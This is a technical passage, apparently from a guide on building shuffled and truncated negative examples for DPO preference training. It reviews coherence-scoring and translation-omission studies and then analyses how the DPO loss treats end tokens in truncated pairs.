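| XLNet, five negatives | 98.6 | 66.9 | 92.8 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| XLNet, full version | 98.6 | 67.2 | 93.4 | 72.0 | 74.6 |

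Most of the improvement comes from training all of XLNet on plain shuffled pairs, although the paper emphasizes the number and hardness of the negatives. On story endings, this training added 20 points over training only the scoring layer. Using five negatives added one more point and the full version another 1.8, while repeated runs of the same model varied by 2 to 3 points. For a builder with limited time, a better starting model looks like a much more reliable way to improve results than an elaborate search for hard shuffles. The search also included no check that the highest-scoring shuffled copies were still worse than the originals, and some may have read perfectly well.

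Another experiment makes it less likely that just any extra training would have produced these gains. In *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023), researchers trained a model on several coherence-related tasks before teaching it to score coherence. As a control, they first trained another model on translation, named-entity recognition and part-of-speech tagging. The control improved little or not at all over a model without this preliminary training.

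Jwalapuram and colleagues' results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. They retrained the unified model and confirmed that it transfers badly. A stronger model trained on the same kind of negatives learned something useful for judging summaries and endings. But they didn't repeat the translation test, where order doesn't help, so their results don't overturn the worst of the earlier failures.

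The full XLNet version also barely improved on the old unified model in the test that most resembles preference data. Jwalapuram and colleagues had four language models continue the same story prompts and asked crowd workers which of two continuations was more coherent. Agreement among the workers was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with the workers was 0.47 for the full XLNet version and 0.46 for the old unified model.

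### Which fault each kind of negative teaches

Jwalapuram and colleagues also trained their pairwise model on intruder sentences, so this training can be compared directly with shuffling on the same CNN articles. The intruder-trained model scored 95.5% on shuffled news without training on any shuffled text. The model trained on next-sentence prediction showed no such transfer, even though its negatives also contained text from other documents. This is probably because the intruders were on a similar topic, so the intruder-trained model could not find them by comparing topics alone.

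Shuffled negatives worked better than intruders for judging summaries (66.6% against 57.9%), while intruders were slightly better for judging continuations by language models (an agreement of 0.50 against 0.48). Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest this is because summaries of one article share most of their content and differ more in arrangement, while two continuations of one prompt can have quite different content.

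Guan and Huang (2020) studied this matching of negatives to faults more closely in *UNION*. They wanted a program that scores machine-written stories, so they first looked at what was wrong with 381 bad ones. Annotators found conflicting logic (wrong causes or an impossible order of events) in 67.5% of them, unrelated words or events in 56.2%, general chaos in 50.4% and repetition in 44.1%. Most had more than one of these faults.

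Guan and Huang then damaged human-written stories in four ways to imitate these faults. They reordered sentences, repeated phrases or sentences, substituted words or whole sentences, and added or removed words such as "not". Half the damaged stories had one kind of damage, and the rest had two to four. A BERT model learned to tell the damaged stories from the originals and to reconstruct the original text.

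On 400 new machine-written stories, the scores had a correlation of 0.37 with human ratings, compared with 0.25 for the story's likelihood under GPT-2 and 0.23 for a competing metric trained on human ratings. Without the reconstruction task, the correlation fell to 0.31, so requiring the model to work out how the text was damaged seems to help. Training on DPO pairs doesn't explicitly require this.

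They also retrained the model four times, leaving out one kind of damage each time. This table shows the correlation with human ratings on all stories, and on smaller sets that combine 19 good stories with bad ones of a single type:

| Damage left out | All stories | Repetition | Unrelated content | Conflicting logic | Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
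| Substitution | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Reordering | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Reordering matters most overall, and its frequency probably doesn't explain why. It was the most common kind of damage, but not by much. Under Guan and Huang's sampling rules, about 63% of negatives would contain a reordering and 55% a substitution.

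In the column for unrelated content, leaving out reordering made almost no difference, while leaving out substitution cut the correlation from 0.51 to 0.42. Shuffled stories taught the model to notice events in an impossible order, but did almost nothing to help it notice unrelated content. These smaller sets contain only 42 to 80 stories, so the exact values are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense.

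What the model learned was also partly specific to the kind of story it was trained on. When Guan and Huang trained it on longer stories from an online forum and tested it on the short ones, the correlation dropped to 0.20.

Mixing shuffles with other negatives also helped in the CoUDA experiments, though by less than the comparison in the previous section suggested. With only shuffled negatives, the scorer by Zhu and colleagues had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings of summaries. Adding generated replacement sentences raised the correlation to 0.60, and adding sentences copied from other documents raised it to 0.57. Most of the CoUDA scorer's 0.15 lead over MultiNeg, a retrained version of Jwalapuram and colleagues' scorer, therefore came from something other than the choice of negatives.

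### Faults that no reordering produces

Shuffling rearranges sentences that belonged together in a good text, which limits the faults it can produce. For comparison, Zhang, Diaz and colleagues (2024), in *DECOR*, collected faults that occur naturally. They took 100 mid-level essays by learners of English, corrected the grammar automatically, and had two experienced teachers check each sentence against everything before it. The teachers marked 446 of 1,352 sentences as incoherent and gave reasons. Here are five of those reasons, with shortened examples and a judgment of whether shuffling could produce the same fault:

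| Fault | Example | Can shuffling produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Something appears without introduction | A text about tours suddenly mentions the guides | Yes, if the introduction now comes later |
| The link between sentences is unclear | A claim and its example lack a "for example" | Partly, since "for example" can end up in the wrong place |
| Contradiction | Gas is getting more expensive, and scientists are making it cheaper | Only if the order of events creates the conflict |
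| Irrelevant sentence | A text about taking risks turns to how fear controls decisions | No |
| Tangent | A text about young people's lack of community spirit turns to the writer's own past volunteering | No |

Zhang and colleagues found that tangents and unclear links were the most common faults in the essays, and that contradictions were rare. Shuffling can't produce tangents and only partly covers unclear links. The mix of faults depends on the writer, since logical errors were far more common in the output of Guan and Huang's story generators than in these students' essays. Neither study counted faults in a current chat model, so a builder would benefit from reading a few hundred of the model's own bad answers before choosing negatives.

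A model trained on shuffled text may detect some faults it never trained on. Jwalapuram and colleagues tested the full version of their model on sets of about 100 short texts in which someone had changed a word or two to make them incoherent. It chose the original every time when the change was a wrong pronoun, such as "it" for a woman, 78% of the time when a "not" was added or removed, and 80% of the time when the change was an absurd number, such as a career record of 6.7 wins. The unified model scored 60% on the "not" changes and 58% on the numbers. XLNet's general knowledge of language may explain much of these results, but they didn't test a version without shuffle training to find out.

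Contradictions across a longer distance are a harder case. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment. In the incoherent version of the title example, Mary orders a cheeseburger although an earlier passage says she is a vegetarian. The coherent version changes only that passage, so that it fits her order.

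Shuffling the coherent story could never produce the incoherent one, because the coherent story has no vegetarian in it. If a builder unknowingly used the incoherent story as the chosen answer, its shuffled copy would also contain the vegetarian and the cheeseburger, so the pair wouldn't directly train the model to avoid that contradiction.

### What newer models detect without shuffled training

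Most of the scorers described so far date from 2019 to 2021. They are useful for comparing kinds of negatives, but today's language models start with much more knowledge of what makes a text coherent.

de Langis and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on their story pairs. All six found the cheeseburger sentence, or its equivalent in the other stories, less likely on average in the incoherent version. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations at the end of that sentence could identify the incoherent story in 80% to 96% of cases. By the end of the story, this had dropped to between 60% and 82%.

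The models did much worse when asked to rate coherence from 1 to 7. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of them, gave coherent stories an average of 6.47 and incoherent ones 4.61. Qwen2.5 7B gave them 6.63 and 6.61. Two models that reason step by step before answering didn't solve the problem, and one of them found inconsistencies in harmless details. De Langis and colleagues warn that the activations may reflect surprise more than incoherence, since a good plot twist is also unexpected. They didn't test proprietary models, so the largest current systems may do better.

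They also report that the models reacted more strongly when an event clashed with its setting, such as old jeans at a formal restaurant, than when a character acted against an established trait. Human reading times for the two kinds of story were about the same. The gap is smaller in relative terms, at least for one of the smaller models. On the original 18 pairs, its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is, rose from 12 to 22 for traits (a factor of 1.8) and from 40 to 84 for settings (a factor of 2.1). However, the classifiers also did better on settings.

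Shuffling text also changes the internal activations of newer models. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes a metric that compares a frozen 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations on different sets of text. As the researchers shuffled more of the sentences, the activations moved further from those for human-written text, beyond what harmless paraphrasing caused. Word counts stayed the same, so a metric based on them did not detect the shuffling.

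A chat model that starts preference training today can therefore probably already tell many shuffled answers from intact ones. It is unclear whether training on the pairs changes how it writes. De Langis and colleagues' results with stories suggest that a model can detect a fault internally and still fail to act on it, at least when asked for a rating.

Coherent text is also not necessarily high-likelihood text. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports a comparison by Ilinykh and colleagues of human and model-written stories about the same sequences of film images. The human stories had the highest overall coherence scores but were also considerably less predictable to the language models. When two answers differ in more than their order, the more likely one may just be blander.

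## How to make a truncated or shortened negative

A truncated negative shows a model what an unfinished answer looks like, unlike a shuffled one, which keeps all of the answer's content. It is also even easier to make, because a program only has to delete part of a good answer. The builder must decide where to cut (the end or the middle), how much to remove, and whether to put an end token after what remains.

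### Where to cut

The place of the cut determines what is wrong with the rejected answer. For the last row of this table, suppose that the repotting answer continues with a section on aftercare:

| Place of the cut | How the rejected answer ends | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a word | "…loosen the roots with your fing" | A broken word |
| Inside a sentence | "…Set it in the new pot and fill the" | An unfinished sentence |
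| End of a sentence | "…loosen the roots with your fingers." | No planting or watering |
| End of a section | "…until some drains out of the bottom." | No aftercare, which the user may not have asked for |

A cut at a random token nearly always falls inside a sentence. The four-sentence answer has 58 places to cut between its first token and its final full stop, and only three are sentence ends. *Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that ends answers early without regard to their content. In the sample examined, the program cut eight answers short, seven of them mid-sentence.

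A model can detect a mid-sentence cut from the last few words without using the prompt, so the pair would mostly train it not to stop mid-sentence, which chat models rarely do anyway. Cutting at the end of a sentence removes this cue. The cut should still not fall inside a code block or table, because an unclosed code block is as obvious as half a sentence.

Cutting the text by characters inside a word can also give the rejected answer tokens that never appear in the original, because the tokenizer may split "fing" differently from the start of "fingers". Cutting the token sequence avoids this, although it can still break a word that spans several tokens.

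Cutting at the end of a section leaves the most natural text, but it is also the most likely to leave a good answer. Suppose a response explains how to repot a plant and then how to look after it, and the cut removes the second section. The shortened response is incomplete if the user asked about both, but it may be better than the original if the user asked only about repotting.

### How much to remove

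Dropping the last one, two or three sentences of the repotting answer removes 19%, 41% or 70% of its words. The largest cut leaves only the advice on choosing a pot, so the answer is obviously incomplete. A reader needs some knowledge of repotting to notice the smallest cut, which removes only the watering.

Small cuts are probably more useful than large ones for teaching completeness because, like small reorderings, they make negatives that are harder to tell from the original. They also carry more risk of a false label, since the last sentence of a chat answer is often an unnecessary closing remark. Varying the amount cut from pair to pair seems sensible, although the rejected answers will still be shorter than the chosen ones.

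Some cut answers need the same kind of repair as shuffled ones. "Finally" appears only in the full version of the repotting answer, so a model could learn to look for that word. If the builder removes the watering step and moves "Finally" to the step before it, the rejected answer is:

> Choose a pot slightly wider than the old one and put some fresh soil in it. Then ease the plant out of its old pot and loosen the roots with your fingers. Finally, set it in the new pot and fill the gaps with soil.

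This now looks like a finished answer, and only the content shows that a step is missing. The builder can also keep a closing remark and delete the steps before it. If the opening says something like "Here are the four steps", the number needs to be changed so that it doesn't reveal the cut.

### The tail or the middle

Here is an omission negative, the repotting answer without its third sentence:

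> Choose a pot slightly wider than the old one and put some fresh soil in it. Then ease the plant out of its old pot and loosen the roots with your fingers. Finally, water it until some drains out of the bottom.

The answer omits moving the plant into the new pot but begins and ends exactly as the good one does, so the model can't tell the two apart by their last words. They also differ in length by only 13 tokens, compared with 25 when the last two sentences are missing.

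As the first section showed, though, removing an inner sentence can also damage coherence. The rejected answer then has two defects, and the builder can't know which one the model learned from. Cutting the end of the text avoids this problem because the remaining text keeps its full context.

### With or without an end token

Adding an end token after the cut makes the early stop part of the rejected text. Without that token, the rejected answer is just the beginning of the chosen one, so it contains no mistake. Whoever builds the dataset shouldn't leave the choice of whether to add the token to the software.

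Training programs often add end tokens automatically when they format a conversation. Checking the final token sequences of a few pairs is the only reliable way to find out what the model will train on.

### Omission negatives in translation

Translation researchers were training models on shortened text well before DPO, and with good reason. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022) reports that in human evaluations, neural translation systems left words out more often than they added them. It gives the example of a German translation that drops the words "after landing".

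Translation is also a convenient task for trying the method, because the source text determines what the translation must contain. A researcher can delete almost any content from a good translation and be confident that the result is worse.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Word Omission Errors in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with single words. They first trained translation models in the usual way, then deleted words from the reference translations, and then trained the models a little further on the pairs. For a source sentence $x$, a reference translation $y$ and a shortened copy $\tilde{y}$, the loss is

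$$J = \max\{\log P(\tilde{y} \mid x) + \eta - \log P(y \mid x),\; 0\}$$

where the constant $\eta$ is the lead that the full translation should have. Suppose $\eta$ is 2 and the model gives the full translation a log-probability of −20 and the shortened copy −19. The loss is then −19 + 2 + 20 = 3. It reaches zero once the full translation leads by 2, and the pair has no further effect.

This loss resembles DPO, though it has no reference model. To check whether training had worked, Yang and colleagues took the gap between the two log-probabilities after training and subtracted the gap before training. The result is the DPO margin without the factor $\beta$, with the starting model as the reference. It was positive for 95% of 500 sampled training pairs and averaged 1.4.

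The extra training took only 150 steps. Human evaluators then counted the omission errors in translations of the test sets into English:

| Method | From Chinese | From German | From Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 362 | 221 | 471 |
| Coverage penalty | 265 | 200 | 383 |
| Word dropout | 245 | 168 | 351 |
| Omission negatives | 122 | 138 | 250 |

The coverage penalty discourages translations that ignore parts of the source, and word dropout removes random words during ordinary training. The omission negatives had one word missing for Chinese and German and three for Russian, the settings with the best automatic scores. Compared with ordinary training, training with these negatives cut omissions by 66%, 38% and 47% respectively. Two evaluators rated the Chinese translations for adequacy, or how much of the source's meaning they kept. Their average ratings rose from 4.25 to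 4.58 and from 4.22 to 4.53 out of 5, while fluency hardly changed.

Longer output could explain part of this, since the negatives were always shorter and Yang and colleagues reported neither output lengths nor counts of added words. But one of their comparisons suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. They made one set of negatives by deleting the most common word from each translation and another by deleting the rarest. The rare word probably consists of more tokens, so deleting it should have created the larger length gap, yet deleting the common word gave better automatic scores in all three languages. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary models tend to omit common words, so negatives missing a common word matched the models' own mistakes better.

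This is the best evidence that training on shortened negatives can make a model's output more complete, but it comes from translation, where the missing words were required.

### Truncated translations with graded labels

Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2024) used larger cuts to train *MetricX-24*, a model that scores translations from 0 (best) to 25. They had noticed that learned scorers can't reliably detect *undertranslation*, in which part of the source is missing from the translation, and they generated training examples to fix this.

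If a translation has several sentences, they remove one at random. If it has only one, they remove 20% to 80% of its words from the end. The first rule would remove one of the four steps in the repotting answer. If we treated the whole answer as one sentence and applied the second rule, the smallest cut would leave it ending with "fill the gaps with", and the largest would leave only "Choose a pot slightly wider than the old one and put".

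Juraska and colleagues give each shortened translation a label between 5 and 25. One example, a translation from Czech labelled 12.75, mentions that Washington imposed sanctions but omits that they were against Iran and that they hurt its economy. The shortened text still ends in a full stop, so it reads as a complete sentence. They don't give a formula, but the labels presumably rise with the share of text removed. A translation that lacks only its final punctuation mark gets 1 point, and an empty one gets 25.

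A preference pair cannot record such grades. DPO receives the same label, "rejected", whether the answer is missing only its last step or everything after the first line.

To test the scorer, they shortened translations from a later year by the same rule and checked how often it gave the original the better score. The scorer can work with a reference translation or from the source alone. This table gives its accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50:

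| Training data in the final stage | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | 68.75 | 81.25 |
| Expert and non-expert ratings | 82.25 | 93.50 |
| Expert ratings and synthetic examples | 96.25 | 96.50 |
| All three | 96.25 | 97.25 |

MetricX-23, the previous version, scored 57.75% with a reference and 63.25% without one. Its only synthetic examples were empty translations and copies of the reference.

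The improvement took little synthetic data. Each kind of synthetic example made up about 1% of the first training stage and 0.02% of the second. But the test used the same rule as the training, so it shows that the scorer learned to detect this kind of cut, not necessarily other kinds of missing content. Adding the synthetic examples to the expert ratings in training barely changed the scorer's agreement with expert ratings of ordinary translations. On English–German, for instance, agreement rose from 61.17% to 61.75%. One likely reason is that severe undertranslation is rare in that data.

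Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, replaced the underlying language model but still used the synthetic examples, including undertranslation, in both training stages. They also let scores exceed 25, because long documents can contain many errors, but left the synthetic labels on the old scale. They consider this a small discrepancy, since most of the synthetic examples are single sentences.

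### Shortened answers alongside DPO

*Self-supervised Preference Optimization* (SPO), by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), is the work closest to preference training on shortened answers. They wanted models to learn how good an answer is, not only which of two is better. During DPO training, their program finds key phrases in the text the model predicts and deletes one to five of them. A small added classifier then uses the model's internal activations to predict how many phrases are missing. Its loss is added to the DPO loss with a weight of 0.1, so both train the model.

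One SPO experiment compared two ways of choosing what to delete, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each summary against a human-written one. The model's summary won 81.0% of the time after plain DPO, 81.6% when SPO deleted random content, and 83.6% when SPO deleted key phrases.

The gain from random deletion is too small to mean much. Targeting key phrases looks more useful, since it improved on DPO in all eight comparisons, across four models and two datasets, by 2.2 to 5.8 points. The method of finding the phrases also matters. Two other keyword extractors gave win rates of 81.6% and 80.8% on the Reddit posts.

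None of this shows that shortened answers work as rejected answers. Li and colleagues used them only for the classifier and left the DPO pairs unchanged. They concede that deleting phrases may make a text less coherent, but aren't worried because the shortened texts have a limited role. The damage would matter more in a rejected answer. Deleting "new pot" from the repotting answer leaves "Set it in the and fill the gaps with soil", and a model trained on pairs like that would mostly learn grammar.

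In another experiment, they trained reward models to score answers and deleted one to three key phrases from 1,000 sampled pairs in each dataset. As they deleted more phrases, the scores of preferred answers fell, but those of dispreferred answers rose. Cutting a bad answer can remove what was bad about it, so a builder should shorten only good answers.

### When a cut answer is no worse

Truncating a good answer doesn't always make it worse. The answer may end with a remark such as "Enjoy your plant in its new home!", a summary that repeats its main point, or a topic that the user never raised. A truncated copy that lacks only these parts is at least as good as the original, and labelling it as rejected teaches the model to pad.

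Asking the model to point out its own surplus sentences may not solve this problem. When Alyosify and colleagues had models identify the redundant sentences in their own answers, the models did no better than chance (0.495 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The main models in the study had 3 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so stronger ones may do better.

Literal repetition is uncommon in ordinary answers, where only about 2% to 6% of sentences restated earlier ones. In the eight answers that the stopping program cut short, all 56 removed sentences contained something new, and the 12 redundant ones were in the part it kept. However, these answers had a limit of 768 or 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 12.5% of sentences were restatements, so long answers are riskier to cut from the end.

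A sentence can add new information that the answer doesn't need. Alyosify and colleagues found that the instruction "Be concise" shortened answers by 36% to 50%, mainly because the models included less content, not because they repeated themselves less. Much of a typical answer may therefore be optional, and deleting an optional part makes a doubtful negative, since the shortened answer may be no worse. This is the main difference from translation, where the source text determines what the output should include.

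Automatic checks can also err the other way, by missing damage. Alyosify and colleagues built a program that hides a sentence when a second model classifies it as implied by the text already shown. Every automatic measure showed little damage, but when they read 936 of the deletions themselves, they found that 59% had removed needed content or damaged the answer's form. In one case, the program hid "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na" because it resembled the user's question, although it was the answer. A small language model, used as a further check, rated about nine in ten of the harmful deletions as recoverable from the remaining text.

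### Checking that the cut removed something needed

The log-probability check for shuffled negatives doesn't work for truncated ones. Extra tokens never raise a text's total log-probability, so a plain prefix always scores at least as high as the original.

A better check starts from the prompt. The builder, or a strong model, lists what a good answer must contain before looking at the cut, and keeps the pair only if the cut removes a listed item. For "How do I repot a houseplant?", the list might be:

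1. Prepare a suitable pot with fresh soil.
2. Take the plant out of its old pot.
3. Put it in the new pot.
4. Water it.

Here is how that list sorts four possible cuts:

| Text removed | Item lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The last sentence | Watering | Keep the pair |
| The last two sentences | Planting and watering | Keep the pair |
| "and loosen the roots with your fingers" | None | Discard it |
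| "Enjoy your plant in its new home!" | None | Discard it |

Some gardeners would add loosening the roots to the list of requirements. Disagreements like this are easier to settle in the list than in thousands of separate pairs, and the builder can avoid cuts that depend on a disputed requirement.

Whoever writes the list should work from the prompt alone, because someone who has just read the answer will tend to list everything in it, and then every cut will seem to remove something necessary. The original answer should contain every item on the list, because otherwise the chosen answer is incomplete too. If a lost item still appears in the remaining text, the cut hasn't removed it.

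The check would have kept the sodium sentence, because the prompt requires exactly one thing and the deletion removes it. It probably works best on prompts with explicit requirements, such as "give five examples" or "compare the cost and the battery life". The list would be nearly empty for "Tell me something about Lisbon", so such prompts are better left out. Automatic judges did badly in the deletion study, so someone should still read a sample of the pairs that pass.

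### Truncation by accident

Preference data can contain accidentally truncated answers. When developers sample answers from a model, they usually set a maximum length, and the software stops any answer that reaches it. A answer stopped this way has no end token and often breaks off mid-sentence. If an annotator still prefers it to the alternative, the unfinished answer becomes the chosen one. Most generation software records whether an answer ended by itself or hit the limit, so these cases are easy to find if the developers save that information.

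Training software can truncate answers further. According to the documentation for TRL, an open-source library for training language models, its DPO trainer by default limits the prompt and answer together to 1,024 tokens and cuts any excess from the end. This removes the end of a long answer, presumably including its end token.

This can spoil truncated pairs in two ways. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens, the chosen answer 900 and the truncated copy 500, counting end tokens. The chosen sequence is 76 tokens too long and loses its ending, while the rejected one fits. Both answers are now unfinished, and only the rejected one has an end token. If the chosen answer instead has 2,000 tokens and the truncated copy 1,200, the trainer cuts both to the same first 824 tokens, leaving identical answers and no training signal.

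The trainer can also keep the end of a sequence, but then it cuts the beginning of the prompt first. Setting the limit above the longest sequence or switching it off is safer. TRL's documentation recommends switching it off for models that handle images, because shortening a sequence may delete part of the image.

Before training, *Q-Reflector* checked that every complete target response fit within the token limit for supervised training. Its responses end with the verdict, so any truncation would have removed the most important part.

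If a filter like this removes every answer without an end token or a final full stop, it may also delete the negatives that the builder truncated deliberately. Running it on the original answers before making the cuts avoids this, and also keeps answers that were already unfinished from becoming chosen ones.

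## What the training loss does with truncated and shuffled answers

A damaged answer shares most of its words with the original, and the log-probabilities of many of those words cancel when DPO subtracts one log-ratio from the other. Training on the pair directly changes only the probabilities that don't cancel. The results below come from algebra on the DPO loss rather than from experiments, and the log-ratios and probabilities in the worked examples are invented.

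### A truncated answer with an end token

The chosen answer consists of a prefix $a$ before the cut, a continuation $b$ after it, and the end token $e$. If the cut comes after the second sentence of the repotting answer, $a$ has 34 tokens and $b$ has 25. When the builder adds an end token after the cut, the rejected answer is $a$ followed by $e$.

A log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a log-ratio is too:

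$$\rho(y_w) = \rho(a) + \rho(b \mid a) + \rho(e \mid a, b)$$

$$\rho(y_l) = \rho(a) + \rho(e \mid a)$$

Here $\rho(b \mid a)$ is the log-ratio of the continuation given the prefix, and every term also depends on the prompt. Subtracting the second line from the first and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the margin:

$$m = \beta\,\big[\rho(b \mid a) + \rho(e \mid a, b) - \rho(e \mid a)\big]$$

The prefix cancels exactly in the loss, because both answers have the same tokens there with the same text before them. Only 27 of the two answers' 95 total tokens affect the loss.

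Training can therefore enlarge the margin by making the continuation likelier, by making the model likelier to stop after it, or by making the model less likely to stop after the prefix. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that some training has produced these log-ratios:

| Part of the text | Log-ratio | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Any value | 0 |
| Continuation | +4 | 0.40 |
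| End token after the continuation | +0.2 | 0.02 |
| End token after the prefix | −2 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 0.62 |

The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.43, and the weight of the pair from 0.50 to 0.35. The builder wanted all of these changes. But the early end token, just one of the 27 tokens, supplies almost a third of the margin. The final end token can never add much. If the model already gave it a probability of 0.8, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.22, whereas the log-probability of the early end token can fall without limit.

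The early end token also competes directly with "Set", the first word of the continuation. A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. At any one position, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits:

$$\log \pi(\text{Set} \mid a) - \log \pi(e \mid a) = z_{\text{Set}} - z_e$$

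So DPO pushes the logit of "Set" up and the logit of the end token down equally hard, and has no direct effect on any other logit at that position. The push on the end token weakens only as the weight of the whole pair falls, whether the model often stops there or almost never does.

### The same cut without an end token

If the builder leaves the end token off, the rejected answer is just $a$, and the margin becomes

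$$m = \beta\,\big[\rho(b \mid a) + \rho(e \mid a, b)\big]$$

The rejected answer's terms all cancel, because the chosen answer contains all of it. The update is therefore the same as in supervised training on the continuation and its end token, multiplied by $\beta$ and by the weight of the pair. The product of $\beta$ and the weight is 0.05 at the start. With the log-ratios from the example, the margin would be 0.42 and the product about 0.04.

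Stopping after the prefix still becomes less likely, because any probability "Set" gains must come from other tokens. But the push on the end token is now proportional to its current probability. At a probability of 0.02, the push is one-fiftieth as strong as in the version with an end token.

Training on a complete answer paired with a truncated copy corrects a model that often stops too early and has little effect on other models. This isn't preference learning, though the effect seems sensible. The builder could get much the same effect from supervised training on the complete answers, without making any rejected ones.

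Training software can make the two versions harder to tell apart. Many programs pad short sequences to a common length, and some use the end token as padding. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) advise against this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces OpenAI's work on training a summarizer with human feedback. When the end token is also the padding token, the program ignores both the real end token and the padding during supervised training, so the model never learns to end a summary and often keeps writing. If a DPO program ignored padding in the same way, both end tokens would drop out of the margin, leaving only $\beta\,\rho(b \mid a)$.

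### How a truncated pair can weaken stopping in general

Training can enlarge the margin without improving anything when the rejected answer is cut off in the middle of a sentence. Suppose the rejected answer ends with "Set it in the new pot and fill the" and then an end token. The model gives that end token a log-probability of −12, so it would stop there about six times in a million. Training might lower the log-probability to −22, so that the model would stop there about three times in ten billion.

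This adds 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 to the margin and cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.31. The output at that point in the text would look the same, because the model almost never stopped there anyway. The pair's weight also falls from 0.50 to 0.27, which leaves a weaker push to make the continuation more likely.

The larger risk is that the change spreads to places where the model should stop. In the extreme case, the model can't tell a finished answer from an unfinished one, and training can only move the logit of the end token up or down everywhere at once. Take the cut after the second sentence again, and suppose the end token has a probability of 0.02 there, 0.03 after the third sentence, 0.9 after the last and almost zero elsewhere. Before multiplying by $\beta$ and the weight of the pair, the pushes on that shared logit are:

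| Place in the text | End token on the cut copy | No end token on the cut copy |
|---|---|---|
| After the second sentence | −1.00 | −0.02 |
| After the third sentence | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| After the last sentence | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Total | −0.93 | +0.05 |

If the truncated answer ends with an end token, the total push on the probability of stopping is strongly negative, and the model would learn to stop less often everywhere. The only upward push is small because the model already stops reliably at the right place. Without the end token, the pushes nearly cancel. Real models can partly distinguish finished from unfinished answers, so the actual effect of including the end token is probably between stopping less often everywhere and what the builder intended.

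The problem would not show up in the loss alone. Suppose the continuation is as likely as before, the log-ratio of the early end token is −15, and the log-ratio of the final end token is −3. The margin is 0.1 × (0 − 3 + 15) = 1.2 and the loss is 0.26, well below the 0.43 of the good example. But the probability of stopping at the proper end has dropped from 0.9 to about 0.04.

### Evidence from end tokens in training

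DPO can make a model worse at ending its answers even when the rejected answers aren't truncated. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the therapist in conversations with autistic children, and wanted them to no longer agree with the children's wrong answers. They used 912 preference pairs. GPT-4.1 helped make most of these by changing as little as possible in a reply.

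To test whether the models stop when a reply is complete, they gave each model a conversation with its full reference reply and measured the probability that the end token came next. DPO made this probability substantially lower than it was after supervised training. When the models continued for another 16 tokens, the end token stayed less likely under the DPO model throughout.

The replies that the models wrote themselves changed too. The table gives results on the 182 test conversations for models based on Qwen2.5-7B:

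| Training | Average tokens | Replies of 30 tokens or more | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 9.54 | 2.20% | 0.98% |
| With DPO | 17.76 | 10.44% | 4.13% |
| With TD-DPO | 7.75 | 0.55% | 0.33% |

In one conversation, a child claims that excavators have wings. The DPO model corrects the mistake but then asks "What type of machine is it?" over and over.

In TD-DPO, the paper's own method, tokens in the rejected reply count double where it differs from the chosen reply and half where the two share text. This returned the end-token probability nearly to its level before preference training. When Lai and colleagues applied the same weights only to the chosen reply, the outputs averaged 17.16 tokens and repetition rose to 5.28%. Training on pairs therefore doesn't have to cause the damage, which depends heavily on how shared text is weighted.

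Length may account for some of the change, since the chosen replies averaged 16.3 characters and the rejected ones 12.8. The replies were also very short and came from a narrow field. Truncated negatives have a larger length gap and often an explicit early end token, so the danger looks greater for them, but no published experiment seems to have measured it.

Some developers have trained models in the opposite direction, by penalizing answers that fail to stop. Huang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, to train a model to write summaries, which a separate reward model scored. The reward model's scores were valid only at the end token. If a summary reached its limit of 53 tokens without one, they replaced its score with −1. They suspect OpenAI did the same in the original work but could not confirm it.

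The penalty for a missing end token encourages short, finished summaries, regardless of what an unfinished one contains. But it doesn't always favor finished summaries. One from the supervised model scored −3.4 and would have scored better without an end token. DPO has no such penalty for a truncated rejected answer without an end token.

### A shuffled answer has the same words in different places

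For a shuffled pair, let $s_k$ be the $k$-th sentence of the original. Let $c_k$ be everything before that sentence in the original and $c'_k$ everything before it in the shuffled copy. If $y$ and $y'$ are the two complete texts without their end tokens, the margin is

$$m = \beta \sum_{k=1}^{4} \big[\rho(s_k \mid c_k) - \rho(s_k \mid c'_k)\big] + \beta\,\big[\rho(e \mid y) - \rho(e \mid y')\big]$$

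Each sentence contributes one positive and one negative term to the margin. The two terms cancel exactly only if the text before the sentence is identical in both answers, which happens when the shuffled copy begins with the same sentences as the original. If the shuffled order is 3, 1, 4, 2, the first sentence already differs, so all 120 tokens of the two answers stay in the margin.

Many of them should nearly cancel, though. After "loosen the roots with your", the next word is almost certainly "fingers", whatever came in the earlier sentences. The difference should gather at words whose likelihood depends on what came before the sentence:

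| Token | Where it stands in the original | Where it stands in the shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|
| "Set" | After the roots are loose | At the start of the answer |
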